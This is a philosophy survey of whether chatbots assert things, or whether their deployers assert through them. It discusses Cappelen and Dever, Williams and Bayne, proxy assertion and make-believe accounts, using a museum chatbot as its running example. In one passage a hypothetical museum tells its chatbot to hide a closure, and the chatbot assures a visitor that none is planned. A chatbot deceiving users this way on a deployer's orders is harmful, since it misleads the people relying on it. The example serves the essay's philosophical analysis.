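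Green and Michel also describe when a machine would have beliefs. It would need representations such as "The marble is in the bowl", and would have to treat them as matching how the world is. It would also have to tell marbles from dice, and infer that a marble in the bowl is not in the cup. A machine would have objectives under similar conditions, except that it would treat the representation as a way the world is to become. This looks like a small piece of the theory that Cappelen and Dever predicted, but Green and Michel use it to argue that machines can speak on behalf of people, not that machines make claims of their own.

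*Going Whole Hog*, by contrast, does not depend on a revised theory. Its "Hog Argument" begins with what Cappelen and Dever call simple observations: when a user asks for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and tells the user that it is Paris, and when told that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, it acknowledges its mistake. They then add a network of connections between capacities: anything that answers questions performs speech acts, anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. They conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, which make assertions among many other things.

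A critic might object that ChatGPT cannot make assertions because assertion requires a concept of truth, which ChatGPT lacks. Cappelen and Dever can reply that ChatGPT does make assertions, so if assertion requires the concept, ChatGPT must have it. They compare this with a murder case. If there is already strong evidence against Smith, and somebody points out that the murderer must have owned a gun, it may be sensible to conclude that Smith owned one. The reply is legitimate when the evidence that ChatGPT makes assertions is stronger than the evidence that it lacks the concept. Cappelen and Dever also insist that any condition on assertion be one that human speakers meet in all their variety, which would exclude many conditions that only typical adults satisfy.

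The first observation is the weak point. Everyone agrees that the right words about Paris appeared after the question, but calling this "answering", in a sense that implies a speech act, assumes what the critic denies. Cappelen and Dever argue that if a chatbot's correct answers did not reveal knowledge, they would be an unexplained fluke. But a talking clock reliably gives the right time without knowing it, and its mechanism explains why. Training might explain the chatbot's record in the same way. Cappelen and Dever could correctly reply that the chatbot handles an enormous range of questions rather than just one, but that reply is closer to Williams and Bayne's argument from flexible behaviour than to a simple observation.

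They also give great weight to the judgement of the hundreds of millions of users who think ChatGPT understands and answers them, and very little to philosophers' thought experiments. The users' judgement is some evidence, but most of them have presumably never had to decide between "it claimed that the museum is open" and "it displayed a sentence that I relied on".

### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne reject the thesis as it stands. They take seriously the objections that chatbots don't understand their outputs, lack beliefs and intentions, can't keep track of what their hearers think, and aren't subject to the norms of assertion. But they also think that a flat rejection should explain why the thesis seemed plausible, and that earlier rejections did not. They therefore treat the capacity for assertion as a matter of degree. Nickel had already made a graded claim in 2013, when he argued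 that text-generating systems meet the criteria for being "speech actants" to a substantial degree.

Williams and Bayne draw on child development. An infant who manages a few hesitant steps isn't clearly a walker or a non-walker, and they suggest the term "proto-walker". Speech develops in much the same way. A toddler who says "dino!" at the right picture may have a very confused idea of what a dinosaur is, but can learn from a parent who says "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". The child's grasp of words, other people's minds and the rules of conversation improves over several years. The child probably doesn't go from asserting nothing to asserting fully on one particular day.

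Williams and Bayne then argue that most objections to chatbot assertion show only that chatbots have some feature of assertion partially. Blind people can partly grasp the concept *red* through its connections with other concepts, and the concepts *infinity* and *energy* never depended much on the senses. There is some evidence that language models have belief-like states. For intentions, they cite experiments in which Todd and colleagues found internal states that represent tasks such as translating from English to Spanish or naming a country's capital, and could start or interrupt the task by intervening on those states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine models' internal representations separately from their dispositions to act. This suits a graded view, since a system might do well on one and badly on the other.

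Chatbots follow the norms of assertion much more closely than toddlers do and have a firmer grasp of many concepts. Williams and Bayne still find it plausible that toddlers are closer overall to making full assertions, though they officially stay neutral.

Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It has the function of informing people and responds to their judgements of its reliability, yet it would be odd to call it even a proto-asserter. Williams and Bayne agree, on the grounds that it can't defend a reading, switch modes or understand anything. They think the label would stop seeming odd if engineers added all of these abilities. This is reasonable, but their answer depends heavily on an open-ended list of features, and they don't state which matter most or how many a machine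 needs.

In a passage that Williams and Bayne quote, Green and Michel doubt that anything can be partly a speech act. They call promising, asserting, appointing and betting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Betting is a persuasive example, because even someone who mumbles at the bookmaker's counter has either placed a bet or not.

The walking analogy doesn't answer this directly, because it concerns a capacity, and a capacity can develop gradually even if each exercise of it either succeeds or fails. Williams and Bayne give a better answer in a footnote, where they explain that proto-assertion is distinct from assertion and relates to it roughly as toddling does to walking. A proto-assertion is then a complete act of a lesser kind, so the view doesn't require anyone to perform part of an assertion. But on this version of the view, the chatbot did not assert that the museum is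 open on Mondays.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, suggests how to describe in-between cases without any partial acts. A person who knows no Swahili can utter "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") with some sensitivity to its grammar, which Austin called a phatic act. A person who also understands the sentence performs a locutionary act, and one who also commits to its content performs an illocutionary act such as assertion. Green argues that language models perform at least phatic acts and stays agnostic about illocutionary ones. So we can safely report that the chatbot produced the sentence "The museum is open on Mondays", but it is harder to justify reporting that it claimed the museum is open. These layers are simpler than a long list of graded features, though they would not capture the difference between a toddler who barely understands "dinosaur" and an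 older child who nearly does.

The graded view explains why intelligent people disagree about chatbots while agreeing on most of the facts. It also identifies evidence that would move a machine closer to assertion or further from it, but it mostly leaves open what follows from a machine's position on that scale. When a toddler wrongly says "zoo!", nobody demands a retraction, because an adult who knows where the child has been is usually nearby, but the visitor had no such adult to ask. "Proto" also suggests something that is becoming an asserter, which is true of nearly every toddler but may never be true of a chatbot.

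### What newer models change

Several of the premises Williams and Bayne relied on in 2024 are now easier to defend. Developers now train models much more on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. This training doesn't reward plausible wrong answers, so Borg's objection has less force for those subjects. It keeps most of its force for questions such as which days a museum is open, unless someone has given the program the correct answer to check against. Chatbots that search for sources can also defend a claim by showing the page it came from, whereas earlier models could only compose a defence.

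Leighton argues that a chatbot's corrections are not genuine revisions, because the chatbot may repeat the same mistake in a new conversation. Many chatbots can now store notes from one conversation and use them in the next, so a correction can last. But the notes are often tied to one user's account, so if a museum visitor corrects the Monday reply, another visitor who asks an hour later may still get the same mistake.

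Leighton's main objection, which does not depend on memory, rests on a distinction between sensitivity to norms, which chatbots have, and responsibility under them, which requires recognising a claim as one's own commitment. He considers this a difference in kind. If he is right, a proto-asserter cannot become an asserter just by getting better at defending and correcting its claims. Butlin and Viebahn hold that people can sanction a chatbot only if losing credibility is bad for it. Greater ability does not settle whether it is, because even a model that always gives correct opening times might not be harmed by losing credibility.

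## The view that developers, deployers or users assert through the chatbot

Suppose a museum's chatbot wrongly tells a visitor that the museum is open on Mondays. The museum has something to lose when people stop believing the chatbot, even if the chatbot itself does not. Visitors who make wasted journeys complain, and may not trust the museum's website again. So perhaps the museum asserted that it was open on Mondays, with the chatbot as its proxy. On this view, the visitor received a real assertion even if chatbots cannot make any of their own.

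### How a spokesperson commits someone else

In March 2017 Barack Obama's spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, announced that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Ludwig uses this as a standard case in *Proxy Assertion*. Lewis's words committed Obama, the principal, just as if Obama had spoken them, and would have done so even if he had been asleep. Ludwig thinks that to be sincere, a spokesperson only has to believe that the principal wants to assert the message, and doesn't have to believe the message itself.

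Ludwig explains this through what the philosopher John Searle calls a status function, which something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has that function. A twenty-dollar bill, for example, buys things only because people treat that kind of paper as money. Similarly, a spokesperson's words commit the principal only if the principal has authorised the spokesperson and the audience understands the arrangement and knows whom the principal has chosen.

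Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, denies that the audience's acceptance matters. She imagines a police chief who appoints a woman, Jane, as the department's spokesperson in a town so sexist that the public ignores her and her fellow officers reject the appointment. Lackey thinks Jane still speaks for the department, because she has the authority to. Authority can come from a vote, a contract or tradition, or from nobody objecting. If one protester keeps talking to reporters on behalf of a crowd, and the others let her, she eventually becomes its spokesperson. Ludwig replies that Jane's position depends on a much larger community, which accepts the legal system that lets the chief appoint her. The dispute matters for chatbots because visitors to a website often don't know what the organisation has authorised.

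Lewis was delivering a prepared statement. Most spokespersons also answer questions in their own words, so the principal can't have intended each sentence in advance. Ludwig therefore attributes only the gist to the principal. When Marie Harf of the US State Department told an interviewer about the campaign against Islamic State, "I think there's a few stages here", the Obama administration asserted that its plan had stages, not that Harf thought so. The principal may disavow details it never intended, and anything that exceeds the spokesperson's authority or clearly contradicts the instructions. But if the principal knows what the spokesperson said and doesn't object, people will often take its silence as endorsement.

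On Lackey's view, a principal can assert many things it has never thought of. In her example, the tobacco company Philip Morris tells its spokesperson that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter asks whether smoking causes disease X, which nobody at the company has ever heard of, and the spokesperson answers that it doesn't. Lackey concludes that Philip Morris has asserted that smoking doesn't cause X.

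She also distinguishes a rogue spokesperson from a bad one. If Philip Morris's spokesperson on smoking announces that the company's favourite film is *Citizen Kane*, the spokesperson has gone rogue, and the company can disown the remark as the spokesperson's own. A bad spokesperson has the authority to speak on the subject but gets the company's position wrong through incompetence or negligence. In that case, the company has made the assertion and has to retract it.

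### Machines as proxies

Nickel was the first to apply the idea to machines. In his example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. He doesn't know what it costs or which brands the shop has. Lisa has to be able to talk to a shopkeeper and choose a bag, but she doesn't have to be capable of running her own life. If somebody asks why they bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who should answer. Nickel thinks that a machine with similarly limited abilities can speak for a person or company.

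It can be unclear on whose behalf a computer speaks, and a company may exploit this. Nickel imagines an airline whose ticket system misses a recent price rise. The airline then refuses to honour the day's sales because they did not reflect its intentions, in effect arguing that nobody was responsible for what the system produced. Nickel expects laws and institutions to settle part of the question of whom a computer speaks for. That makes the proxy view partly a proposal about whom to hold responsible, and *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* disputes whether pointing to a chatbot's owners fills the gap in responsibility.

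Green and Michel try to state when a machine's words are its principal's speech acts. Their main condition is that the words fall within the principal's "illocutionary commitments". For example, a state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, even before an official writes to that person. The official who sends the letter only puts the commitment into words. Green and Michel argue that the official therefore doesn't need the complex intentions that Grice thought a speaker needed.

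They then describe two machines that could do such a job. Traffic I sends automatic letters to speeding drivers, such as a €50 fine for driving at 100 km/h where the limit is 80. Green and Michel doubt that it asserts anything, because explaining its behaviour doesn't require beliefs or objectives. RobotCop patrols the hard shoulder, asks drivers for their side of the story, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to €20. Because the best explanation of RobotCop's behaviour would mention its beliefs and objectives, Green and Michel conclude that it would perform speech acts on behalf of the police department. They had no existing machine in mind, and claimed only that a machine like RobotCop was technologically possible.

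The commitments condition is hard to apply to mistakes. The museum's policy commits it to the claim that it is closed on Mondays, so a reply that it is open falls outside its commitments. On a strict reading, the museum would again assert only its chatbot's correct answers. Green and Michel can hardly accept this, because they say that a tax official who manipulates the figures to invent a debt has lied on the state's behalf. Presumably the kind of business that the proxy conducts has to fall within the principal's commitments, not each sentence.

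Arora (2024) extends the idea of proxy assertion to machines that nobody would credit with beliefs, and holds that they assert on behalf of their designers or deployers. Williams and Bayne report that the account counts talking clocks and talking thermometers as making proxy assertions. It seems right to include the clocks but not the thermometers.

### Finding the principal in three cases

The principal of the museum's chatbot is the museum, which put it on its own website to answer visitors' questions. The developer is more like an agency that trains receptionists and hires them out. Such an agency may vouch for their general competence, but not for what they tell people about a client's opening hours. Some of what the chatbot says is not the museum's claim. If it adds "I'm a huge fan of the Roman gallery", nobody would report this as the museum's position, just as nobody would attribute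 Harf's "I think" to the administration.

It is less obvious that the museum asserted the false reply about Monday. If an old page among the museum's records gave the wrong hours, the chatbot passed on what the museum had supplied, and the museum has no grounds for disowning it. But if the museum had told the chatbot to answer only from its records and the chatbot filled a gap, Ludwig's rules would seem to let the museum disavow the reply, because the chatbot went beyond its instructions. Lackey's distinction suggests the opposite. The museum put the chatbot there to talk about matters such as opening hours, so the chatbot resembles a bad spokesperson, and the museum has made a false claim that it must retract. This seems the better verdict, because it would be strange if two visitors read the same words in the same window and the museum had told only one of them something false, depending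 on where the chatbot's error came from.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, whether Richard III had the princes in the Tower killed, and it answers that he probably did. OpenAI trained the model and offers the assistant, so it is the only obvious candidate for principal. But it would be odd to report that OpenAI thinks Richard was probably guilty. The company has presumably never taken a position on this, and another user might well get a more sceptical answer the same day.

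Williams and Bayne object that typical conversations with chatbots lack the clear principal that typical proxy assertions have. They base this on Freiman's point that no human is directly involved in producing a chatbot's answers. A defender of the proxy view could compare OpenAI to an encyclopedia publisher, which also stands behind many claims its directors have never considered. But an encyclopedia's editors choose the contributors and check the entries before publication. OpenAI is more like a thermometer maker, which vouches for its product without asserting each reading.

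But if the same user asks what a ChatGPT subscription costs, OpenAI has a definite position and good reason to want its assistant to convey it. The company could then be the principal for one answer in a conversation and not for the next. The missing principal is therefore a serious problem for the proxy view if it is meant to cover chatbots in general, but not if it applies only where an organisation has given a chatbot a job to do. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that defenders may regard this narrower scope as an advantage.

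A user asks an assistant to write an email to a friend, reads the draft and sends it. If the email includes "The museum is open on Mondays, so let's meet there at eleven", the user asserts that the museum is open on Mondays, just as a minister who delivers a speechwriter's text asserts what is in it. There is little need to call the assistant a proxy. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue in *Authorship and ChatGPT* that ChatGPT is not an author, partly because it cannot take responsibility for its texts. If they are right, only the sender could answer for the email.

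The friend, however, may not know who wrote it. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, thinks this uncertainty threatens emailed promises, orders and job offers. If such acts require a speaker's intention, recipients could respond to them only when they know the author is human. If recipients keep responding as before, they seem to accept that language models can promise and order. Cousens would avoid this choice by making an utterance's force depend on its contribution to the "conversational score", a running record of where a conversation stands, rather than on anyone's intention.

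A sender who has read the message intends to send its words as their own, and that is the intention that matters, whoever drafted them. The difficulty is more serious if the user lets an AI agent answer email unsupervised. The user has then never seen the sentence about Monday, and is in much the same position as the museum.

A text also lacks something when its sender has adopted it rather than written it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that because people have to listen to one another's utterances as assertions, they owe it to one another to make them assertions. A sender who forwards a plausible paragraph without considering whether it is true has arguably failed to do this, although the friend can still complain to the sender if it is false. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026),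 makes a related point about emails on philosophy, which is that a view is more likely to be worth thinking about if an expert wrote the text than if a language model generated it. The friend may similarly assume that anyone who wrote about Monday opening had looked it up.

### Whether anyone must have chosen the sentence

Defenders of the proxy view have to explain how the museum could assert a sentence that nobody there knew about, chose or would have approved. Ludwig links asserting something through a spokesperson to intending to represent it, or at least something it straightforwardly follows from. The museum never intended to represent itself as open on Mondays.

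The example of disease X shows that ignorance alone doesn't prevent a company from asserting something. But the spokesperson's answer follows from the company's official view, whereas the Monday reply contradicts the museum's. Lackey's sloppy lawyer, through whom a client may accept a settlement the client never wanted, is a closer comparison. Ludwig also allows, in a footnote, that a group can authorise its spokesperson to make policy for it, and is then committed to statements it did not intend. He compares this to a general power of attorney.

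These replies share a weakness because a person meant the sentence in each case. Lackey's definition requires a spokesperson who "reasonably intends to convey the information". She also considers a case without such a spokesperson, in which three members of a committee each upload some information to an automated system. The system combines it and publishes a conclusion as the committee's view, although no member is aware of that conclusion. Lackey says that the committee has not, strictly speaking, asserted the conclusion, because nobody intends to convey it. The members could also learn it by reading the report, which she thinks they could not do if it were their own assertion.

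Her second reason is doubtful, because a client can learn a point of law from what a lawyer says on the client's behalf. The first is harder to answer. If somebody must intend to convey the particular claim, the museum has asserted nothing through its chatbot unless the chatbot has intentions, and the proxy view was supposed to make that question unnecessary. The best response is probably that a general intention can be enough. If the committee had announced beforehand that it would stand by whatever the system reported, it would be much harder to deny that the report was its own.

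### Script or discretion

Butlin and Viebahn offer a dilemma for the proxy view, which Williams and Bayne adopt. Some proxies read from a script, and the assertion belongs entirely to the principal. Others are free to interpret the principal's views, and they make their own assertions about what the principal believes. People can penalise these proxies for getting those beliefs wrong. If chatbots are like script-readers, the proxy view classes them with talking clocks and ignores everything that made chatbot assertion seem plausible. If they are like proxies who interpret, they need the understanding, the attitudes and the relation to norms that critics say they lack.

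Ludwig would probably resist this description of the interpreter. On his account, a spokesperson who chooses the words still asserts on the principal's behalf, not in her own voice. But he holds that the role still requires her to exercise her own agency, and that her intentions help to fix what her words mean. A chatbot without intentions couldn't fill the role as he describes it.

Green and Michel more or less accept that a proxy with discretion needs a mind of some sort, but they try to weaken the requirement. On their account, RobotCop needs beliefs and objectives, but not consciousness or Grice's layered intentions. Someone who thinks that current language models have beliefs and objectives could say that the museum's chatbot meets this requirement too, but anyone else would need a further argument.

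The museum could also accept that its chatbot is a conduit, but an unusually flexible one. Ludwig's notion of a status function, which he applies to human spokespersons, suggests how this might work. A banknote has a status function without being an agent. Perhaps the text in the museum's chat window has one too, because people accept that whatever appears there on certain subjects counts as the museum's word. The chatbot would then generate the text without speaking for anybody, and the museum would assert through the text much as it does through a painted board.

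Williams and Bayne would object that this view underrates chatbots. But the view can accept that chatbots defend and correct their answers, as long as it denies that those abilities make an answer the museum's assertion. The dilemma is a stronger objection to the attempt to explain why chatbots seem to be asserting things than to the claim that people can assert things through chatbots, which Butlin and Viebahn themselves accept and which the dilemma does little to undermine.

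### Endorsement in advance and disclaimers

This view depends on what Williams and Bayne call "blanket endorsement", in which an organisation endorses a system's outputs before seeing them. A museum that endorsed everything its chatbot said would also be endorsing the chatbot's nonsense. Endorsing only the true answers would be worthless to visitors, because they could not hold the museum responsible for false ones.

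Lackey's idea that authority extends over a domain allows a middle position between these. The museum can stand behind whatever its chatbot tells visitors about opening hours, tickets and access, whether true or false, without standing behind what the chatbot says about football. People accept this kind of risk when they give a broker control of their investments or a lawyer control of a case. They do not approve each decision, and they cannot undo one merely because they dislike it.

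The domain also needs limits on how users obtain answers. Suppose a visitor spends twenty minutes coaxing the chatbot into saying that tickets are free for life. The statement is on a permitted subject, but Ludwig treats assertion as something speaker and audience do together, with the audience trying to find out what the speaker is representing as true. This visitor is instead trying to get the chatbot to say a particular thing, so the museum can reasonably deny having made the statement. The museum doesn't have that excuse with the visitor who simply asked about Mondays.

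Many chat windows carry a notice that the chatbot "may make mistakes". Taken literally, this does not cancel an assertion. Authors often admit in a preface that some errors must remain in the book, and readers still take them to be making assertions in it. A museum guard may also make mistakes when answering visitors. Visitors can use the notice on a museum's chatbot to judge how much confidence to place in its answers, but the museum can still be the one giving them.

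The notice "This chatbot does not speak for the museum" would be different, because it denies the authority on which the arrangement depends. On Ludwig's account, it should work if visitors see and believe it. On Lackey's account, this is less certain, because the chatbot may acquire that authority in practice if the museum has it answer hundreds of visitors a day and never objects to the answers. Lackey discusses a similar conflict between a king whom everybody accepts as speaking for the nation and a queen to whom the law gives that role. She thinks somebody has to resolve the conflict before there is a fact about who speaks for the nation.

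In an example from Ludwig, Donald Trump's spokesperson, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, was asked whether Trump believed Obama's denial. She replied that she wasn't "buying that" herself, but also said that she couldn't speak for the president. Viewers could take her opinion as the administration's, and the administration could later deny that it was. A museum gets much the same benefit when it invites visitors to ask its chatbot about opening hours but adds a general disclaimer in small grey type. Whether or not a court would hold the museum responsible for the answers, the invitation seems to matter more than the disclaimer.

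A specific disclaimer is more convincing than a general one. If a museum states in the chat window that the chatbot cannot confirm opening hours, and links to a page that lists them, the museum does not stand behind the chatbot's answers on that subject. London Museum's advice to use the ordinary site search for its official positions is a disclaimer of this kind.

Disclaiming every answer would also make the chatbot less useful. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief or an action only if someone accepts responsibility for them. They also warn against holding individuals responsible for claims they have not asserted, which might happen to a museum employee who only switched the chatbot on. If they are right, and a museum succeeded in disowning every answer, the chatbot's answers would give visitors no reason to come on Monday.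 This may be too strong, since a visitor could still trust the chatbot on its record, as people trust a thermometer.

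## The view that nothing is asserted

If a chatbot cannot make claims of its own, and the museum has disowned its answers, then perhaps nobody told the visitor that the museum was open on Mondays. Anyone who takes this view of chatbots in general has to explain what the exchange lacked, and why people use chatbots so successfully without it. Mallory mainly addresses the second question, and proposes that users are playing make-believe. Others address the first question, and look for what is missing either in a speaker's own decisions and interests or in the respect that conversational partners have for each other.

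### Props and make-believe

Mallory accepts the standard theories on which chatbot outputs have no literal meaning, but maintains that someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. To reconcile the two, Mallory borrows the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. For Walton, a proposition is fictional if people playing some game of make-believe are supposed to imagine it. When children agree that the floor is lava, it is fictional that a child who steps off the sofa has stepped into lava. A prop is an object that helps determine what the players are supposed to imagine. A doll is a prop because children playing with it are supposed to imagine that it is a baby. If the doll falls into the bath, then in the game a baby has fallen into the bath, whether or not anyone planned it.

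An object can serve as a prop whatever its maker intended. An actor can stab Caesar with a banana, even though the farmer who grew it never intended that use. Walton says that if cracks in a rock happened to spell out a story about three bears, people could still read and enjoy it. Mallory treats the text in a chat window as a prop of this sort, one that directs the user to imagine that a speaker has said something.

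People usually care about props for the sake of the story. Readers of Sherlock Holmes, for example, care about Baker Street because Holmes lived there. In *prop-oriented* make-believe, people use the story to learn or convey something about real things. Walton's example is telling someone that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where a real town is. Mallory thinks many conversations with chatbots are prop-oriented.

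### Weizenbaum's secretary

The best-known story about people being fooled by a chatbot is about ELIZA, a program created by Joseph Weizenbaum. Playing a therapist called DOCTOR, it mostly turned users' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even a short encounter with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

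Mallory finds this diagnosis hard to believe, because a belief affects what else a person thinks and does. If the secretary had believed DOCTOR was an intelligent being, she would presumably have thought that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. She might also have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was typing about private matters and didn't want a colleague to watch. Theatregoers cry over a character's death without believing that anyone has died. On Mallory's reading, the secretary likewise knew that ELIZA was producing strings of text and that DOCTOR's questions were part of the game.

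This is a more plausible account of the secretary than Weizenbaum's, though Mallory concedes that Weizenbaum, unlike Mallory, was there. The general argument is less secure because it assumes that users are either under a mass delusion or engaged in make-believe, when they might have some third attitude to a chatbot.

### Getting a fact out of the game

If the museum's chatbot had correctly answered that the museum is closed on Mondays, a speaker would have told the visitor so only within the game, and the visitor would still need to use the claim outside it to plan their week. People do this easily. On Mallory's view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, since Siri says nothing. But a listener who wants to know when the film starts can drop the pretence and keep the part that answers the question. Mallory cites an account of how this works by the philosophers Daniel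 Hoek and Stephen Yablo, who call it exculpature.

People can take claims out of a game with a Ouija board just as easily, but they don't learn anything from it. For Mallory, whether people can learn from a game depends on how its prop works. The marks on a calculator's screen correspond reliably and systematically to the results of the sums people type in, so it makes sense to treat them as answers. How this works for chatbots depends on their architecture and training data, and Mallory offers no general theory of it. So make-believe explains how a visitor can read the text as a statement about Mondays, but it isn't a reason to trust that statement.

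Make-believe also works better for some outputs than for others. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz accept Mallory's account of statements for the sake of argument, but deny that it extends to apologies. A visitor who pretends that the chatbot's apology is real can only imagine more about the chatbot, such as that it regrets the mistake, and learns nothing about the museum or anything else in the world. They allow that this could change if a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, because its apologies would then carry information.

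### Whether users are pretending

Someone on the bus who looks up a museum's opening hours doesn't seem to be playing a game, and many users would deny that they are. Magnus and colleagues reply that the pretence need not be conscious. People who tell a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there aren't thinking about a Greek hunter, but they would readily agree, if challenged, that there is no hunter in the sky.

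That reply turns fictionalism into a prediction about what users would say if challenged, and they would probably say different things. Some would agree that the chatbot never really told them anything, while others would insist that it told them something false. Mallory accepts that some people are mistaken, such as those who argue with a Twitter bot believing it is a person. But a user who knows that ChatGPT is a program and thinks programs can make claims is neither mistaken in that way nor pretending. This user holds a philosophical opinion that Cappelen and Dever share.

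People can also talk about a machine's mind without believing or pretending that it has one. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) treats fictionalism as one of several stances people can take towards a robot called NAO. In its example, John and a child named Anne invent a story in which NAO is a friend, and whatever John says about NAO's beliefs has an unspoken "in the story" in front of it. Another is reductionism, on which such talk is about the robot's physical workings. A visitor who says the chatbot "thinks" the museum is open may only mean that its records or training lead it to output this.

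A fictionalist could respond that people *ought* to treat chatbot conversations as make-believe, even if they don't now. Mallory can't easily say this, because Mallory thinks a good theory must describe how people actually engage with chatbots. Mallory's other condition is that the theory allow people to gain knowledge from that engagement.

Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism treats chatbots like calculators. Mallory more or less accepts this. The philosopher Ernest Sosa writes of asking a calculator questions and getting answers, which Mallory interprets as a small game of make-believe. Mallory regards newer chatbots as more convincing characters in a similar game, but no more real. Williams and Bayne, however, think that chatbots have become more like human speakers in substance, not just in appearance.

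The objection is at least partly right. Animators give a game character a sad face because the story needs one, whereas a chatbot that changes its answer after a visitor quotes the museum's leaflet is responding to the leaflet's content. Mallory can acknowledge this difference, since trust in a chatbot is supposed to depend on how it works. But Mallory's account treats the difference as relevant only to the chatbot's reliability, not to whether it said anything. Williams and Bayne add that Mallory compares using a chatbot to using a scientific model, which some philosophers also regard as make-believe. If all of science is fictional in this sense, it is no longer clear how a fictional speaker differs from a literal one.

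### Deciding to say something

Mallory's theory covers only the chatbots of 2023, and allows that later systems might have the intentions those chatbots lacked. Other philosophers think intentions are the main issue. If ants happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would not be asserting it, because they wouldn't be trying to say anything. Williams and Bayne use this example to explain the objection that chatbots lack the attitudes an asserter needs.

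The classic version of the objection is Bernard Williams's 1973 argument about machines that cannot be insincere. In a passage that Williams and Bayne quote, he ties assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker apply similar reasoning to ChatGPT, and argue that we can explain its texts by how it estimates each next word, without appealing to beliefs or intentions. Williams and Bayne also cite Gubelmann, who denies that language models have intentions and points out that they have no intrinsic interests. A museum's chatbot seems to have only the purposes that people give it, unlike a sparrow, which wants things whether or not anybody has a use for it.

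If the argument from word prediction worked, it would also show that people have no intentions. A complete account of the guard's nerve cells might explain every sound the guard makes without mentioning intentions, but nobody would conclude that the guard has none. It is better to ask whether a model has states that function as beliefs and intentions.

There is some evidence that language models have internal states that resemble beliefs. Williams and Bayne describe experiments in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. A model with such states could in principle output something that contradicts them. Bernard Williams thought machines lacked this kind of gap between belief and speech.

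A contradiction between a chatbot's reply and the information it was given does not show that the chatbot decided to deceive anyone. Suppose a museum instructs its chatbot to keep an unannounced closure secret, and when a visitor asks, the chatbot replies that no closures are planned. The reply contradicts information in the chatbot's input, and the chatbot has not malfunctioned. But it is natural to say that the museum decided to deceive the visitor and the chatbot carried out that decision.

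The case that language models have intentions is stronger when a model works on a long task. Companies now run language models as agents that pursue a goal for hours, sometimes much longer. If a museum asks such an agent to check the opening hours on all its web pages, the agent may draw up a plan, find a page that contradicts the others, look for the most recent notice, and report which page is wrong. The plan guides what the agent does an hour later, and the agent revises it when a step fails, much as people act on and revise their intentions. It is therefore much harder than it was in 2023 to maintain that language models have no intentions of any kind.

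This doesn't show that a chatbot's one-line reply about Mondays was intentional, since the model may have produced it without any plan. The agency view could be right about the museum's chatbot and wrong about the agent, even if both use the same model.

Planning also doesn't show that a model has interests of its own, because someone else sets the agent's goal. But it is unclear why assertion should require such interests. An employee who reports the opening hours only because a manager asked has still made an assertion. Gubelmann's side could reply that the employee has a life outside the task and something to lose by getting it wrong. But that is a reason to think people can hold the employee to the report, which has more to do with commitment than with agency.

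Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models cannot perform speech acts because they do not understand other minds. Drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen claims that the models cannot learn or understand causal relations, and so do not understand other minds if that means having a causal theory of them. The causal premise looks weaker for agents than for models that only read text, because an agent that changes a line of code and runs the program to see what happens is doing a simple experiment. Williams and Bayne also note that people often talk to one another without much reasoning about each other's minds, so requiring speakers to understand other minds in this way may be too demanding even for adult humans.

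### Respect between speakers

Defenders of chatbots can still appeal to "quasi-assertion", which is supposed to pass on knowledge without these attitudes. Almotahari, in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, tries to rule out this reply by examining how assertion passes on knowledge when everything goes well. Paul Grice held that rational conversation is cooperative, with each party contributing what the conversation's purpose requires. Almotahari argues that this cooperation requires *discursive respect*, a disposition to give the other person's goal its proper weight when deciding how to advance the conversation, and to act accordingly. A guard who has it will take care to get the opening days right because the visitor needs to know them.

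Discursive respect must be returned, since a person who benefits from someone else's effort in a joint activity without making any is "mooching". Almotahari gives the example of asking a lost-looking stranger at a station whether they need help and, when they say yes, explaining that you were just curious. Walking away while somebody is mid-sentence is a similar offence, and calls for an explanation or apology. But a user who closes the tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no discursive respect for the user, because otherwise the user would owe it some. The chatbot is therefore not a cooperative speaker, and since Almotahari thinks assertion requires the ability to be one, it cannot make assertions.

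Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who feel uncomfortable when a video game rewards them for hurting a virtual dog. The players know the dog isn't real, but the pretence affects their feelings.

The closed-tab example shows that a user can't treat a chatbot unfairly, but it doesn't obviously follow that the chatbot lacks discursive respect, a disposition to work out what the user needs and fit its answer to that. Almotahari already allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a very young child who owes none back, because the arrangement isn't unfair. If closing a tab isn't unfair either, the chatbot might also respect a user who owes it none.

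Almotahari would say that anything that plays the role of discursive respect must come with a claim to fair treatment. The suggested basis for that claim is a kind of vulnerability, since a person can "feel small" when others brush them aside and a current language model can't. But then the argument rests mostly on vulnerability, and so depends again on whether chatbots have interests.

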